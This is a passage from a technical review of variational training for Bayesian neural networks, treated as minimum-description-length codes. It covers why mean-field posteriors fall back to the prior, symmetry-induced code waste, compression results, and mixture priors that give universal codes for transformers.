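Cinquin and colleagues first tested whether the approximate posterior was at fault. They replaced the Gaussian with Laplace, logistic, Cauchy and Student distributions, which differ mainly in how often they produce extreme values. Accuracy stayed between 82% and 88% on tagging and at about 10% on MNIST. *Analog Bayesian neural networks* (2025) also found that the shape of each weight's distribution hardly affects predictions in mean-field networks if the mean and variance stay the same. A unit adds up many noisy inputs, so by the central limit theorem its total noise is close to Gaussian whatever that shape is. Neither result rules out an improvement from letting weights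 depend on one another, which is how Ober and Aitchison shortened their codes.

Next they trained 900 transformers with SGD, studied how the weights were distributed, and chose new priors to match. No single family of distributions fitted the weights on every task. The new priors raised the log-likelihood in almost every case, but on tagging the gain was at most about 2%. The log-likelihood there had started near −18, compared with −3.7 for ordinary training.

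On MNIST the gain was 27% with a Gaussian posterior. If the percentage refers to the log-likelihood itself, that is an increase from −3.18 to about −2.32 nats. A network that gives every digit a probability of 10% scores −2.30, and three of the other four posterior families also end up within 0.03 nats of that value. The better priors seem to have replaced confident wrong guesses with uniform ones, which is weak support for Cinquin and colleagues' conclusion that the prior is partly at fault.

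Placing the distribution on the attention weights instead did work. A transformer computes these weights afresh for each input, and they determine how much each word or image patch influences the processing of another. Cinquin and colleagues made them random, either by adding Gaussian noise before the network normalises them or by drawing them from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces sets of positive numbers that add up to one. Both versions came close to ordinary training on tagging and MNIST, and Dirichlet attention had a better likelihood on the synthetic tasks. The network's own weights keep single, exact values in this method. Its KL term penalises information in the attention pattern but not the description length of the network, so its success is little evidence about the effect of penalising the description length of weights.

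It is unclear how hard Cinquin and colleagues tried to improve the variational runs. They show that the likelihood was very sensitive to the width of the prior, but in describing their training they don't mention introducing the KL term gradually, which Hinton and van Camp had needed to do even with four hidden units. The results are good evidence that the standard procedure can fail badly on a transformer, but much weaker evidence that no procedure would work.

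### Comparisons since 2025

A fair comparison would give both methods the same tuning effort, which is difficult because variational training has more settings. *The Sensitivity of Variational Bayesian Neural Network Performance to Hyperparameters* (2025) describes tuning as seemingly harder for Bayesian networks than for ordinary ones, and often closer to an art than a science.

Most recent studies have not compared variational training with a single, equally well-tuned network. *Bayesian Neural Networks versus deep ensembles for uncertainty quantification* (2025) compared ensembles with two variational methods for modelling the forces between atoms. The ensembles generally did better, but both variational methods had notably lower force errors when training data were scarce. This fits Hinton and van Camp's expectation that controlling the information in the weights helps most when there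 are few examples.

*Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared mean-field training with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that draws samples from the posterior itself. Mean-field training was less accurate in networks with one hidden layer but often comparable in deeper ones. After a similar comparison, *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) called the practical success of mean-field training "highly dataset and architecture dependent". These results suggest that the mean-field posterior is not always a poor choice, but they don't show that it improves on ordinary training. The newer variational optimiser IVON performed about as well as AdamW, a standard optimiser, in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025).

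### Calibration

Many researchers use variational training to improve calibration rather than accuracy. A network is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of its predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. Even a useless network can be well calibrated, such as one that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10% and is right about 10% of the time.

Variational training has a mixed record on calibration. Cinquin and colleagues found that its average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.052 on tagging, compared with 0.030 for ordinary training, and 0.097 on MNIST, compared with 0.022. But in one test from *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), Bayes by Backprop had the smallest gap of the variational methods, 0.008, with an accuracy of 98.15%. The most accurate method in that test, at 98.21%, had a gap more than twice as large.

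Inputs unlike the training data are a harder test. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) states that variational networks become less certain where data are sparse, as a Bayesian method should. But it also cites large evaluations in which these networks were often overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, and concludes that the standard objective is not enough to produce well-calibrated predictions.

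### Storage

Variational methods have done best at shrinking networks for storage. A weight whose noise is large compared with its mean contributes little, so it can be deleted. Blundell and colleagues removed 95% of the weights from one of their MNIST networks, and its error rose only from 1.24% to 1.29%.

Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov (2017), in *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks*, made deleting weights the aim of training. They used a prior under which the KL term depends only on the ratio of a weight's noise to its mean, and falls as that ratio grows. On MNIST they cut the number of weights in a small convolutional network by a factor of 280, and its error was 0.75%, compared with 0.80% for the original. On CIFAR-10 they kept the error of a 15-layer network at 7.3% with 48 times fewer weights.

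The CIFAR-10 network, though, had to start from weights already found by ordinary training with dropout and weight decay. When it started from random weights, the method deleted too many of them before training could make them useful. The variational stage therefore preserved accuracy that other methods had produced. The prior also doesn't integrate to one, so the KL term is defined only up to an arbitrary constant and gives no actual code length.

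Louizos, Ullrich and Welling (2017), in *Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning*, deleted whole units and used the noise on the remaining weights to decide how many bits each layer needed. Combined with a step that groups similar weights, this shrank an MNIST network by a factor of 771, while its error rose from 0.9% to 1.0%. A larger CIFAR-10 network shrank by a factor of 116, and its error rose from 8.4% to 9.2%. The CIFAR-10 run also started from an ordinary trained network, because random starts gave accuracy 1 to 2 points lower.

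Even compression on this scale does not necessarily produce a useful code for the labels. The CIFAR-10 network began with about 15 million weights, so at 32 bits each it still takes roughly 4,100 kbits after compression, about 25 times the length of the raw-label code. The MNIST network began with about 430,000 weights and compresses to about 18 kbits, well below the 199 kbits of its raw labels.

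The storage advantage was not reliable on larger problems. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) tested the method of Molchanov and colleagues on a translation transformer and a 50-layer image classifier trained on ImageNet. The method gave inconsistent results, and simply deleting the smallest weights worked as well or better with less computation.

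## Why does the approximate posterior fall back to the prior?

A weight that stays at the prior adds no bits to the code, so a good code should leave many weights there. Mean-field training often leaves too many, including weights the network needs to predict well. Ober and Aitchison's measurements on CIFAR-10 suggest that this happens largely because mean-field training assumes the weights are independent. Letting each layer depend on the ones below shortened the code by 27 kbits with the same network and prior. Several groups have since worked out why assuming independence pushes weights back to the prior.

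### Overpruning

In *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, Trippe and Turner (2018) trained networks with one hidden layer of 50 tanh units on six small regression datasets. On Boston Housing, which has 506 records with 13 inputs each, mean-field training switched off 39 of the 50 units.

A hidden unit affects the prediction only through its output weight. If training pins that weight near zero, the weights leading into the unit can return to the prior without making the labels any harder to predict. Suppose the prior is N(0, 1), and a unit has 13 incoming weights and one output weight, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. These 14 weights add about 47 bits to the code. Pinning the output weight at zero with a standard deviation of 0.01 takes about 6 bits, and the incoming weights add none once they match the prior. Switching off the unit therefore saves about 41 bits,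 so training keeps the unit only if it shortens the code for the labels by more than that. The output weight can't return to the prior as well, because the unit would then add random noise to every prediction.

A description-length method should remove a unit that saves fewer bits than it adds, but Trippe and Turner found evidence that training removed too many units. The total code length fell steadily during training, while the network's averaged predictions improved at first and then got slightly worse on both the training and test data. Overfitting would have made only the test predictions worse, so this was underfitting.

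They also tested whether the optimiser was the cause. They drew a network's weights from the prior, used it to generate 5, 25 or 100 examples, and started training with the means at the true weights and very little noise. As the noise grew, training still switched off many of the units, though fewer when there were more examples. With so few data, the exact posterior would be wide for most output weights, whereas the mean-field posterior was tightly concentrated at zero. The exact posterior can keep many uncertain units because their weights can be correlated, so that their errors offset one another. A mean-field posterior draws each weight independently, so every uncertain output weight adds noise to the prediction.

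Trippe and Turner discovered the pruning while investigating a puzzling result. They had compared three families of approximate posterior, each containing the one before. The first adds noise of a fixed size to every weight, the second is the usual mean-field Gaussian, and the third allows any correlations within a layer. The table gives the average log-likelihood per test example in nats, where higher is better.

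| Dataset | Fixed noise | Mean-field | Full covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Housing | −2.54 | −2.62 | −2.89 |
| Concrete | −3.07 | −3.00 | −3.24 |
| Energy | −0.58 | −0.57 | −1.16 |
| Power | −2.78 | −2.79 | −2.83 |
| Wine | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.98 |
| Yacht | −0.70 | −1.00 | −2.26 |

With the same prior, the best code from a richer family is at least as short as the best code from a simpler one. Yet the richest family predicted worst on all six datasets. Mean-field did worse than fixed noise on four of them, though only the gap on the yacht data is large.

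Both comparisons are confounded. The first two families used the local reparameterisation trick, which draws separate noise for each training example and so reduces the variance of the gradients. Trippe and Turner could not use it with full covariance, so those networks may simply have trained badly. They also tuned the size of the fixed noise on held-out data, whereas the mean-field networks had to learn theirs from the code length, which may explain some of the advantage of fixed noise. Trippe and Turner tuned the prior separately for each family, so the code lengths are not comparable.

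They suggested that overpruning also explains why other researchers could delete most of the weights from variational networks. But heavy pruning is a fault only when it makes predictions worse, and those networks kept nearly all their accuracy, so they mostly didn't need the deleted weights.

### What happens as networks get wider

Overpruning gets worse as a network grows relative to its data. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma et al., 2022) proves that, under certain conditions, the network's predictions converge to those of the prior as its width increases.

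The theorem covers fully connected networks of any depth with M units in each hidden layer. Every weight has an N(0, 1) prior, and the network divides the sum entering each later layer by √M to keep the predictions on the same scale at any width. The activation function must be odd (φ(−z) = −φ(z)), like tanh, with a bounded slope. The likelihood must be Gaussian with a fixed noise level, as in ordinary regression. Under these conditions, for any fixed dataset, the predictions of the best mean-field posterior approach those of the prior as M goes to infinity. The exact posterior does fit the data in this limit, so the failure comes entirely from the approximation.

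The proof first shows that the KL term can't grow with the width. The prior is itself a mean-field distribution, with a KL term of zero, so the best posterior q* must give a code at least as short as the prior's:

KL(q* ‖ p) ≤ (data term under p) − (data term under q*)

As the network widens, its predictions under the prior converge, and so does the first data term. The second data term has a lower bound that depends on the noise level. The KL term therefore has an upper bound that is the same for every width.

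The next step limits how far a given KL term can move the predictions. With one hidden layer, the mean prediction is 1/√M times a sum over units, in which each unit contributes its mean output weight times its mean activation. Multiplying the two means is valid only because the weights are independent. If a unit's incoming weights have mean zero, an odd activation is positive as often as it is negative, and its mean is zero. So training has to move the means of both the incoming and the outgoing weights away from zero, and the KL term grows with the squares of both. For a network without an output bias, this leads to

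|mean prediction at x| ≤ (2/3) × √((1 + |x|²/D) / M) × KL

where D is the number of inputs and KL is in nats. With one input, |x| = 1 and a KL term of 10 nats, the mean prediction can be at most 0.30 at width 1,000 and 0.03 at width 100,000. If the labels are −1 and +1, such a network can barely begin to fit them.

However, the ceiling on the KL term rises in proportion to the number of training examples. If a larger dataset allows a KL term of 10,000 nats, the limit at width 1,000 is about 298, which is no restriction. Bringing the limit back down to 0.30 would take a billion hidden units. Deeper networks need to be wider still before the guarantee applies. Coker and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are too loose to be useful at the widths people normally use.

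On very small datasets, networks revert to the prior at much smaller widths than the bound requires. With two training points labelled −1 and +1, Coker and colleagues found that the mean prediction was within about 0.01 of the prior's once the width passed 1,000. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* also reports that mean-field networks with sigmoid units reverted to the prior at widths of 1,000 and 2,000.

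Better optimisation would not help, because the theorem applies to the best mean-field posterior. In an earlier version of the work, *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, Coker, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2021) started optimisation from means already trained to fit the data, and this made little difference.

The theorem fails for activations that are not odd, such as the ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. A ReLU unit's mean activation under the prior is positive and depends on the input x. Moving the mean of each of the M output weights from 0 to 1/√M adds 1/(2M) nats per weight to the KL term, or half a nat in total at any width. The mean prediction then equals the mean activation, which does not shrink as the network widens. Coker and colleagues built a dataset whose labels lie close to this function of x, and a ReLU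 network about four million units wide could fit it.

But this gives the network only one shape of function with so small a penalty. On the original two-point dataset, the wide ReLU network closely resembled the prior. On the other datasets tested, it was unclear whether wide ReLU networks were approaching the prior, but they tended to fit the data less well than narrow ones.

Large image classifiers seem to avoid fully reverting to the prior. In *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions*, Ryum and Kang (2026) trained mean-field versions of ResNet20, a 20-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 at up to 32 times its normal width. At the largest width, predictions averaged over 128 draws from the posterior were nearly as accurate as those from the mean weights, so the network had not reverted to the prior. The network meets few of the theorem's conditions,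 since it performs classification, uses an activation function that is not odd, normalises its activations, and has a prior with the same variance at every width.

Although their posteriors could give each weight its own precision, the learned standard deviations varied little within each hidden layer at 16 and 32 times the normal width. Each layer had close to a single noise level, much like Trippe and Turner's fixed-noise family.

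### Paying for choices that don't affect the labels

Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues (2022) gave a more general explanation in *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference*. Many changes to a network's weights leave its function unchanged. The exact posterior covers all the equivalent settings, but an approximate posterior with a single peak has to be centred on one of them. The code then includes bits that specify which one, even though those bits carry no information about the labels.

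They measured the wasted code length by comparing a mean-field posterior q₀ with a distribution q_mix that spreads the same solution over all its equivalent parameter settings. Under their conditions, the two have the same data term, but the code for q₀ is longer by exactly KL(q₀ ‖ q_mix), which they call the invariance gap. The gap is zero when q₀ equals the prior, so the objective favours the prior more than it would without the gap.

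The simplest case is reordering the hidden units, which for a layer of 200 units can add at most log₂ 200!, or about 1,245 bits. This is far too little to explain the 18-kbit gap on MNIST. Tanh networks also allow flipping the signs of all the weights into and out of a unit, but that adds only one bit per unit.

Permutations could matter more when there are few labels. The 50 units in Trippe and Turner's network can be ordered in 50! ways, which account for up to 214 bits. This is about 0.4 bits for each record in Boston Housing, enough to noticeably favour falling back to the prior.

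A mean-field posterior can waste far more bits when the weights can change continuously without affecting the predictions. Kurle and colleagues analysed a linear model that predicts a label from the average of K weights. Raising one weight and lowering another by the same amount leaves the average unchanged, which they call translation invariance. The data determine only the average, so the exact posterior is narrow in that one direction and as wide as the prior in the other K − 1. A mean-field posterior treats the weights as independent, so it can make the average precise only by making every weight precise. Narrowing the average to a tenth of its standard deviation under the prior takes 2.6 bits with the exact posterior. With a mean-field posterior over 1,000 weights, it takes 2.6 bits for each weight, or about 2,600 bits, and predicts the labels no better.

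Mean-field training therefore produces a less precise average as K grows. The table shows how much of the prior's variance remains in the prediction, using Kurle and colleagues' formulas with ten identical observations and a noise variance of about 0.06. They scale the prior so that the average has a variance of 1 for every K.

| Weights | Exact posterior | Mean-field posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
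| 10 | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 85% |

Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, extended this to Bayesian linear regression in general. They prove that for inputs distributed like the training data, the mean-field posterior is on average at least as uncertain as the exact one. They also confirm the usual view among statisticians, that mean-field posteriors are too confident, for inputs that point in random directions. The excess uncertainty on inputs like the training data is greatest when there are many weights and the data vary in only a few directions. With 1,024 weights and data along a single line, the mean-field predictions were almost indistinguishable from the prior's.

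In Kurle and colleagues' linear model, only the variance of the posterior reverts to the prior, although they describe the whole posterior as reverting. Odgers and colleagues show that in linear regression the best mean-field posterior always has the same mean as the exact one, so predictions made with the mean weights are unaffected. The code would still be long, because the data term is an average over random draws of the weights. In the wide networks that Coker and colleagues studied, the mean prediction also reverts to the prior.

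The amount that translation invariance adds to the code is harder to determine for a real network. The weights of a unit with 1,000 inputs can change in 999 directions without affecting its activation on one example, but fewer directions leave its activation unchanged on every example in a large dataset. Kurle and colleagues had no efficient way to calculate the gap for a network and ran no experiments. Odgers and colleagues trained only two small networks, on data with a single input. Both networks fitted the data reasonably well on average, but the one with 512 units per layer gave much less certain predictions than the one with 16.

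Still, continuous changes are a better candidate than permutations for explaining the missing kilobits. The waste from permutations has a low upper limit, whereas the waste in the linear example grows with every weight that has to be precise. Continuous changes would also explain why Ober and Aitchison's correlated layers helped so much, since correlations let a posterior specify a combination of weights precisely without specifying each weight precisely.

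### Can a mean-field posterior be good enough?

Researchers disagree about whether the mean-field family is too restrictive or training picks the wrong member of it. Foong, Burt and colleagues showed in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) that the family itself is too restrictive for networks with one hidden layer. They trained ReLU networks with 50 hidden units on two separate clusters of data. The exact posterior should be less certain in the gap between the clusters, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples from that posterior, was less certain there. The mean-field network was as confident in the gap as near the data.

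This follows from a theorem about networks with one hidden layer. As the thesis *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) summarises it, under several conditions the variance of the prediction between two points can't exceed the sum of the variances at those points. The restriction provably disappears with more layers. With two hidden layers and enough units, some mean-field posterior comes as close as desired to any combination of mean and variance.

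Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) were encouraged by this second result, and argued in *Liberty or Depth* that deep networks don't need complicated posteriors. They found that a mean-field network with three hidden layers of 100 units became less certain between clusters, though not as much as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Foong and colleagues were more pessimistic because the deeper networks they trained still tended to be overconfident.

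Both can be right, because a good mean-field posterior can exist without having a short code. Under Coker and colleagues' theorem, which also applies to deep networks, the shortest mean-field code may belong to a posterior that ignores the data. The thesis also reports trying temperatures from 0.1 to 100 in the three-layer demonstration to balance the prior against the data. The demonstration is therefore good evidence of what deep mean-field networks can represent, but weaker evidence of what they learn when the KL term has its full weight.

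### Posteriors with correlated weights

A posterior that allows correlations can avoid much of the waste in the linear example, but it may be slow to train. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* estimates that, on wide networks, variational training with a full covariance would take at least a hundred times as long as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which would defeat the purpose of using a variational method.

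Several newer methods allow only some correlations between weights. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* builds each weight matrix from two thin matrices and puts the posterior on those. Weights that share an entry of a thin matrix then vary together. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, thin matrices with ten columns need only about 40,000 means and variances, compared with 2 million for a mean-field posterior. But the prior also moves to the thin matrices, so this changes the model as well as the approximation. If the code gets shorter, the change in the model may be part of the reason.

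*VIKING* (Fadel, Roy and colleagues, 2025) uses a posterior designed around the weight changes that leave a network's function the same. It treats two subspaces of the weights as independent of each other, but the individual weights are still fully correlated. This is close to the posterior the linear example requires, which is narrow in one direction and wide in the rest. The paper reports that approximate Bayesian inference in deep networks is "far from a lost cause" when the posterior reflects this geometry.

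Modelling correlations only within layers doesn't always improve predictions. It shortened Ober and Aitchison's code for CIFAR-10 but slightly reduced accuracy. Trippe and Turner's full-covariance networks did worse than mean-field ones, perhaps because of noisy gradients.

A closer approximation to the exact posterior doesn't guarantee better predictions. Trippe and Turner list results from an earlier study that used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which approximates the posterior more closely, on the same six datasets. That method beat their mean-field networks on four, but did worse on the energy data (−0.93 compared with −0.57) and the yacht data (−1.62 compared with −1.00), though the two studies may have differed in other ways.

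### Accounting for permutations

Permutations can do more than add a fixed number of bits if the posterior lies between two orderings instead of at one of them. Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries*, fitted a single Gaussian to an equal mixture of two Gaussians. When the two peaks were less than about five standard deviations apart, the fitted Gaussian was centred halfway between them. In a network, the weights halfway between two equivalent solutions may represent a worse function than either.

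They therefore trained a posterior that averages over all orderings of the units. It makes the same predictions as the single-peaked posterior it is built from, because reordering the units doesn't change the network's output, but its KL term no longer includes the bits for choosing an ordering. Computing this reduction exactly would require summing over every ordering, so they estimated it from 5 to 20 random ones.

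On MNIST, with one hidden layer and 20 orderings, the gains were very small.

| Hidden units | Mean-field accuracy | Averaged over orderings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88.38% | 88.41% |
| 10 | 93.22% | 93.22% |
| 20 | 94.84% | 94.91% |
| 30 | 95.43% | 95.55% |

The difference at 30 units is larger than the variation between runs, but it amounts to 12 of the 10,000 test digits. The saving in code length is also small, because 30 units can be ordered in 30! ways, which saves at most 108 bits over 60,000 labels.

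Gelberg and colleagues expect a bigger benefit in wider networks, and the gains do tend to grow with width. They prove that the distance from a solution to its nearest reordered copy, relative to the size of the weights, shrinks as the hidden layer widens. But their bound is proportional to the number of inputs and outputs divided by the logarithm of the width. MNIST has 784 inputs and 10 outputs, so the bound is uninformative at any practical width unless its constant is very small. Their estimate of the saving also becomes noisier in larger models, which currently limits how far the method can scale.

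When the copies are far apart, a mean-field posterior concentrates on one of them without making the predictions worse. *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference* (2025) gives conditions under which this must happen. For two equally likely Gaussian peaks about seven standard deviations apart along at least two coordinates, the best mean-field approximation puts no more than 1% of its probability around one of them. According to *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026), a single sampling chain will also almost surely stay within one ordering of the units, under a symmetry assumption. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can therefore predict well without visiting the other copies.

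Ryum and Kang's experiments suggest why training would avoid the region between distant solutions. The researchers averaged the means and standard deviations of pairs of separately trained posteriors, without matching up the hidden units. At 32 times the normal width, the averaged mean weights still classified CIFAR-10 images fairly well, but adding the posterior's noise removed most of that accuracy. Averaging had weakened each layer's signal, so the noise variance was about four times as large relative to the signal as before. A posterior there would need many more bits to encode the labels.

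### Making only some weights random

Another option is to drop the distribution over most of the weights. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) compared fully and partly random networks under four inference methods. Making every weight random did not consistently improve predictions, and some partly random network usually did better. In Cinquin and colleagues' transformers, restricting variational training to the first attention layer likewise made tagging much more accurate. Kurle and colleagues also point to a method that learns a distribution over only a few factors that modify each weight matrix. The matrix itself keeps exact values, so training incurs no penalty for choosing among its equivalent settings.

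These networks may predict better because the training objective no longer counts the bits needed to describe most of their weights, which are exact rather than random. Under a Gaussian prior, a weight's KL term goes to infinity as its noise goes to zero, so an exact weight has no finite variational code. The sender would have to round each exact weight and transmit it as in a two-part code, which takes far too many bits for a large network, no matter how few bits the random weights need.

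Exact weights add nothing to the description length only if sender and receiver can agree on them before seeing the labels. For example, they could draw all the incoming weights of a hidden layer from a shared random seed and train only the output weights. Coker, Pan and Doshi-Velez note that such a network avoids the problem with width, because extra hidden units add no penalty for their incoming weights. However, its hidden units can't learn from the data.

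## Does a Gaussian prior measure the wrong kind of simplicity?

A better approximate posterior can shorten the variational code only as far as the exact Bayesian code, whose length depends on the network and the prior. The prior determines which networks have short descriptions. Under a fixed Gaussian prior, the number of bits a weight adds depends only on how far its mean is from zero and how precise it is. A layer of a million weights that all equal 0.7 therefore takes as many bits as a layer with a random mix of 0.7 and −0.7 at the same precision, even though the uniform layer can be described in one sentence. The code is also no shorter when a layer copies the one below it, or when a ten-line program could generate the weights.

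Shaw and colleagues think this may be one reason for the poor record of variational training. If a regularity has no short description under the prior, the objective does not reward weights that encode it. They suggest that even the shortest codes possible under earlier objectives may be much longer than necessary.

### Weights that are all +1 or −1

If every weight in a layer is either +1 or −1, each weight holds one bit of information. But under the prior N(0, 1), a weight with mean +1 and standard deviation 0.01 adds 6.6 bits to the description length, and a smaller standard deviation adds more.

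If the prior is instead an equal mixture of two narrow Gaussians, centred on +1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.01, then a posterior with mean +1 and the same standard deviation coincides with one of the peaks. The prior density there is half the posterior density, since the other half of the prior's probability is around −1. The KL term is therefore log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Making the peaks and the posterior ten times narrower doesn't change this.

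In Shaw and colleagues' version of the example, the receiver needs only the sign of the weight. They write that a Gaussian prior takes much more than 1 bit to make the sign nearly certain, but this overstates the difference. If the mean is r posterior standard deviations from zero, the smallest possible KL term is ½ log₂(1 + r²) bits. One bit therefore gives the correct sign 96% of the time, 1.3 bits give it 99% of the time, and 2.3 bits reduce the chance of error to one in a million. The two-peak prior saves many more bits when the weight's exact value matters.

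Training can also learn the positions of the peaks. If the weights take only a few distinct values, the best mixture has a narrow peak at each value, with a share of the probability equal to the fraction of weights there. The average number of bits per weight is then the Shannon entropy of the values, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the fraction of weights with the i-th value. For a layer in which 90% of the weights are 0, 5% are +1 and 5% are −1, the average is 0.57 bits, compared with about 6 under N(0, 1) at a standard deviation of 0.01. The sender must also transmit the position, width and share of each peak, but a million weights can use the same mixture, so this adds little per weight.

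The code length under a mixture prior depends on how often each value occurs, but not on how the values are arranged, so a checkerboard of +1 and −1 weights takes 1 bit per weight, the same as a layer filled in by coin flips.

### Simplicity as the length of a program

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it, so it covers every regularity a computer could exploit. A large checkerboard and the first million digits of π both have low complexity, but a long run of coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself.

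The choice of programming language changes an object's Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant. A program written in one language can run in another if it comes with an interpreter, and the interpreter's length doesn't depend on the object. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, because some programs run forever and no algorithm can identify all of them. It becomes computable if we consider only programs that finish within a given amount of time and memory.

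Shaw and colleagues apply the idea to the function f that a network computes, which takes an input and returns a score for each possible label. K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f. They call a two-part code universal if its shortest message is at most a constant longer than that of any other two-part code, on every dataset. The constant may depend on the two codes but not on the data. They prove that universal codes exist, and that the shortest message has length

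min over f of [ K(f) − log₂ P(labels | inputs, f) ]

up to a constant. This is the best possible total for a program and the labels it helps to predict.

A code is universal if its models can compute every computable function and its prior gives at least one version of each function a description of about K(f) bits. This condition is easier to meet for neural networks because many settings of the weights compute the same function, and only one of them needs a short description. The other settings may have much longer descriptions. Networks trained with some other objective may end up with those settings, so a universal code may be a poor way to compare them.

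A real network has limited time and memory, so it can't compute every function. Shaw and colleagues therefore consider a family of codes, one for each time limit R_t and memory limit R_s. The family is asymptotically optimal if each code's shortest message is at most a constant longer than the shortest message based on programs that run within the same limits. The constant must be the same for every dataset and pair of limits. As the limits grow, more programs can run within them, and the guarantee approaches that of a universal code.

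### How a transformer can store and run a program

Shaw and colleagues prove that such a family exists for transformer encoders, which read a whole sequence and classify it. Their proof uses weights that make a transformer emulate a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes one step at a time. They generate these weights with ALTA, a compiler that turns symbolic programs into transformers.

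The network places R_s extra tokens in front of its input. Each token's embedding is a list of learned weights, one of which stores a bit of the program as +1 or −1. The attention and feed-forward weights act as an interpreter for the program. Each layer carries out one step of the Turing machine, and two more layers turn the result into label scores. Because every layer has the same weights, a longer computation needs more layers but no more weights to describe.

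For a program z with |z| bits, the description length works out as follows under a learned mixture prior:

- The |z| weights that store the program add 1 bit each, as in the +1 and −1 example.
- The network never reads the program weights of the remaining tokens, so their posterior can equal the prior, and they add nothing.
- The other weights in the embeddings are the same for every token, so a single narrow peak describes each set, and they add nothing either.
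- The interpreter has a fixed number of weights, which add a constant number of bits.

The total is |z| bits plus a constant, as the definition requires. The proof depends on sharing weights across layers and mixture priors across tokens. If each layer had its own weights, the description would grow with the running time. If each token's embedding had its own mixture prior, the sender would have to transmit more prior parameters as the memory grew, so Shaw and colleagues use one mixture for each position in the embeddings, shared across all the tokens.

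The posterior in this proof treats every weight as independent. It still avoids the waste that Kurle and colleagues found in mean-field codes, because precision adds no bits when the prior has an equally narrow peak in the same place. However, the unused program weights need a posterior with two peaks, and the usual mean-field Gaussian has only one.

### What happens without these features

Shaw and colleagues also derived upper bounds, each up to an added constant, for simpler two-part codes. Quantisation here means restricting the weights to a few values, for instance with a learned mixture prior. With an adaptive prefix length, the sender chooses how many program tokens to use and transmits that number in log₂ R_s bits.

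| Quantisation | Adaptive prefix length | Shared layers | Upper bound on the description of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Program length + log₂ R_s |
| No | Yes | Yes | A multiple of program length, + log₂ R_s |
| No | No | Yes | Proportional to R_s |
| No | No | No | Grows with both R_s and R_t |

With all three features, a 1,000-bit program in a network with room for a million program tokens takes about 1,020 bits plus the constant. Without any of them, the bound grows with the total number of weights, as it does when the sender transmits every weight at a fixed precision.

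Weight decay corresponds to a fixed Gaussian prior, so it lacks quantisation. The multiple in the second row could still be quite small. If the network uses only the sign of each program weight, a variational code with a Gaussian prior needs about 2.3 bits per program bit, at a one-in-a-million chance of error. Unused weights can stay at a Gaussian prior without adding bits, as they can with a mixture. The Gaussian shape may therefore only about double the length of the program itself. Separate layers could increase the length more, because an ordinary transformer that repeats the same step in 40 layers has to describe the interpreter 40 times.

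Another problem is that practitioners usually enlarge a transformer by widening its layers, whereas this proof adds program tokens and leaves the layers unchanged. Shaw and colleagues found that storing the program in the feed-forward weights requires a number of weights proportional to the square of the program's length, and the bound also grows quadratically, even with quantisation and shared layers. For a 1,000-bit program, the bound is on the order of a million bits. They leave open whether a better construction exists.

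These are all upper bounds, so a looser one doesn't prove that the shortest code is longer. The table shows which codes have a good guarantee, but it can't show that a Gaussian prior caused the long codes measured in experiments.

### Limits of the guarantee

The constant could matter a great deal on real datasets because it includes the description of the interpreter. The raw-label code for CIFAR-10 is only 166 kbits long, so the guarantee would be worthless there if the interpreter took more than that. Shaw and colleagues argue that a mixture with enough peaks can keep the constant fairly small. But it becomes negligible only as the dataset's complexity grows.

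Emulating a Turing machine is also a wasteful way to use a transformer, which is good at performing many numerical calculations in parallel. Shaw and colleagues treat the emulation as a worst case and expect a flexible prior to allow shorter codes of a quite different kind. The theory doesn't determine how much shorter they would be for a network of fixed size. The proof also covers only transformer encoders, whereas most measurements of variational codes come from convolutional and fully connected networks.

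Finally, the guarantee applies only to the shortest code in the family, and training may not find it. In Shaw and colleagues' experiments, standard optimisers found much longer codes than one the researchers had built by hand.

### Learned mixture priors before 2025

Researchers had tried learned mixture priors before variational training existed. In *Simplifying Neural Networks by Soft Weight-Sharing*, Nowlan and Hinton (1992) proposed a penalty that treats a set of weights as simple if they fall into clusters of similar values. They modelled the weights as a mixture of Gaussians and adjusted the mixture while the network learned, because nobody knows in advance where the clusters should be. Their penalty worked better than earlier complexity penalties on two problems.

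One test of this kind of penalty was predicting the yearly number of sunspots from a series of fewer than 400 points. According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, statisticians' best model switched between two linear formulas. A network did better with a form of weight decay that penalises large weights less heavily, and better still with soft weight-sharing. The learned mixture prior did improve generalisation, but on a dataset so small that almost any sensible penalty might have helped.

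The 1992 penalty used single values for the weights and implicitly encoded all of them at the same precision. Hinton and van Camp removed that restriction a year later but kept a learned mixture as the prior. Later variational methods mostly went back to simpler priors.

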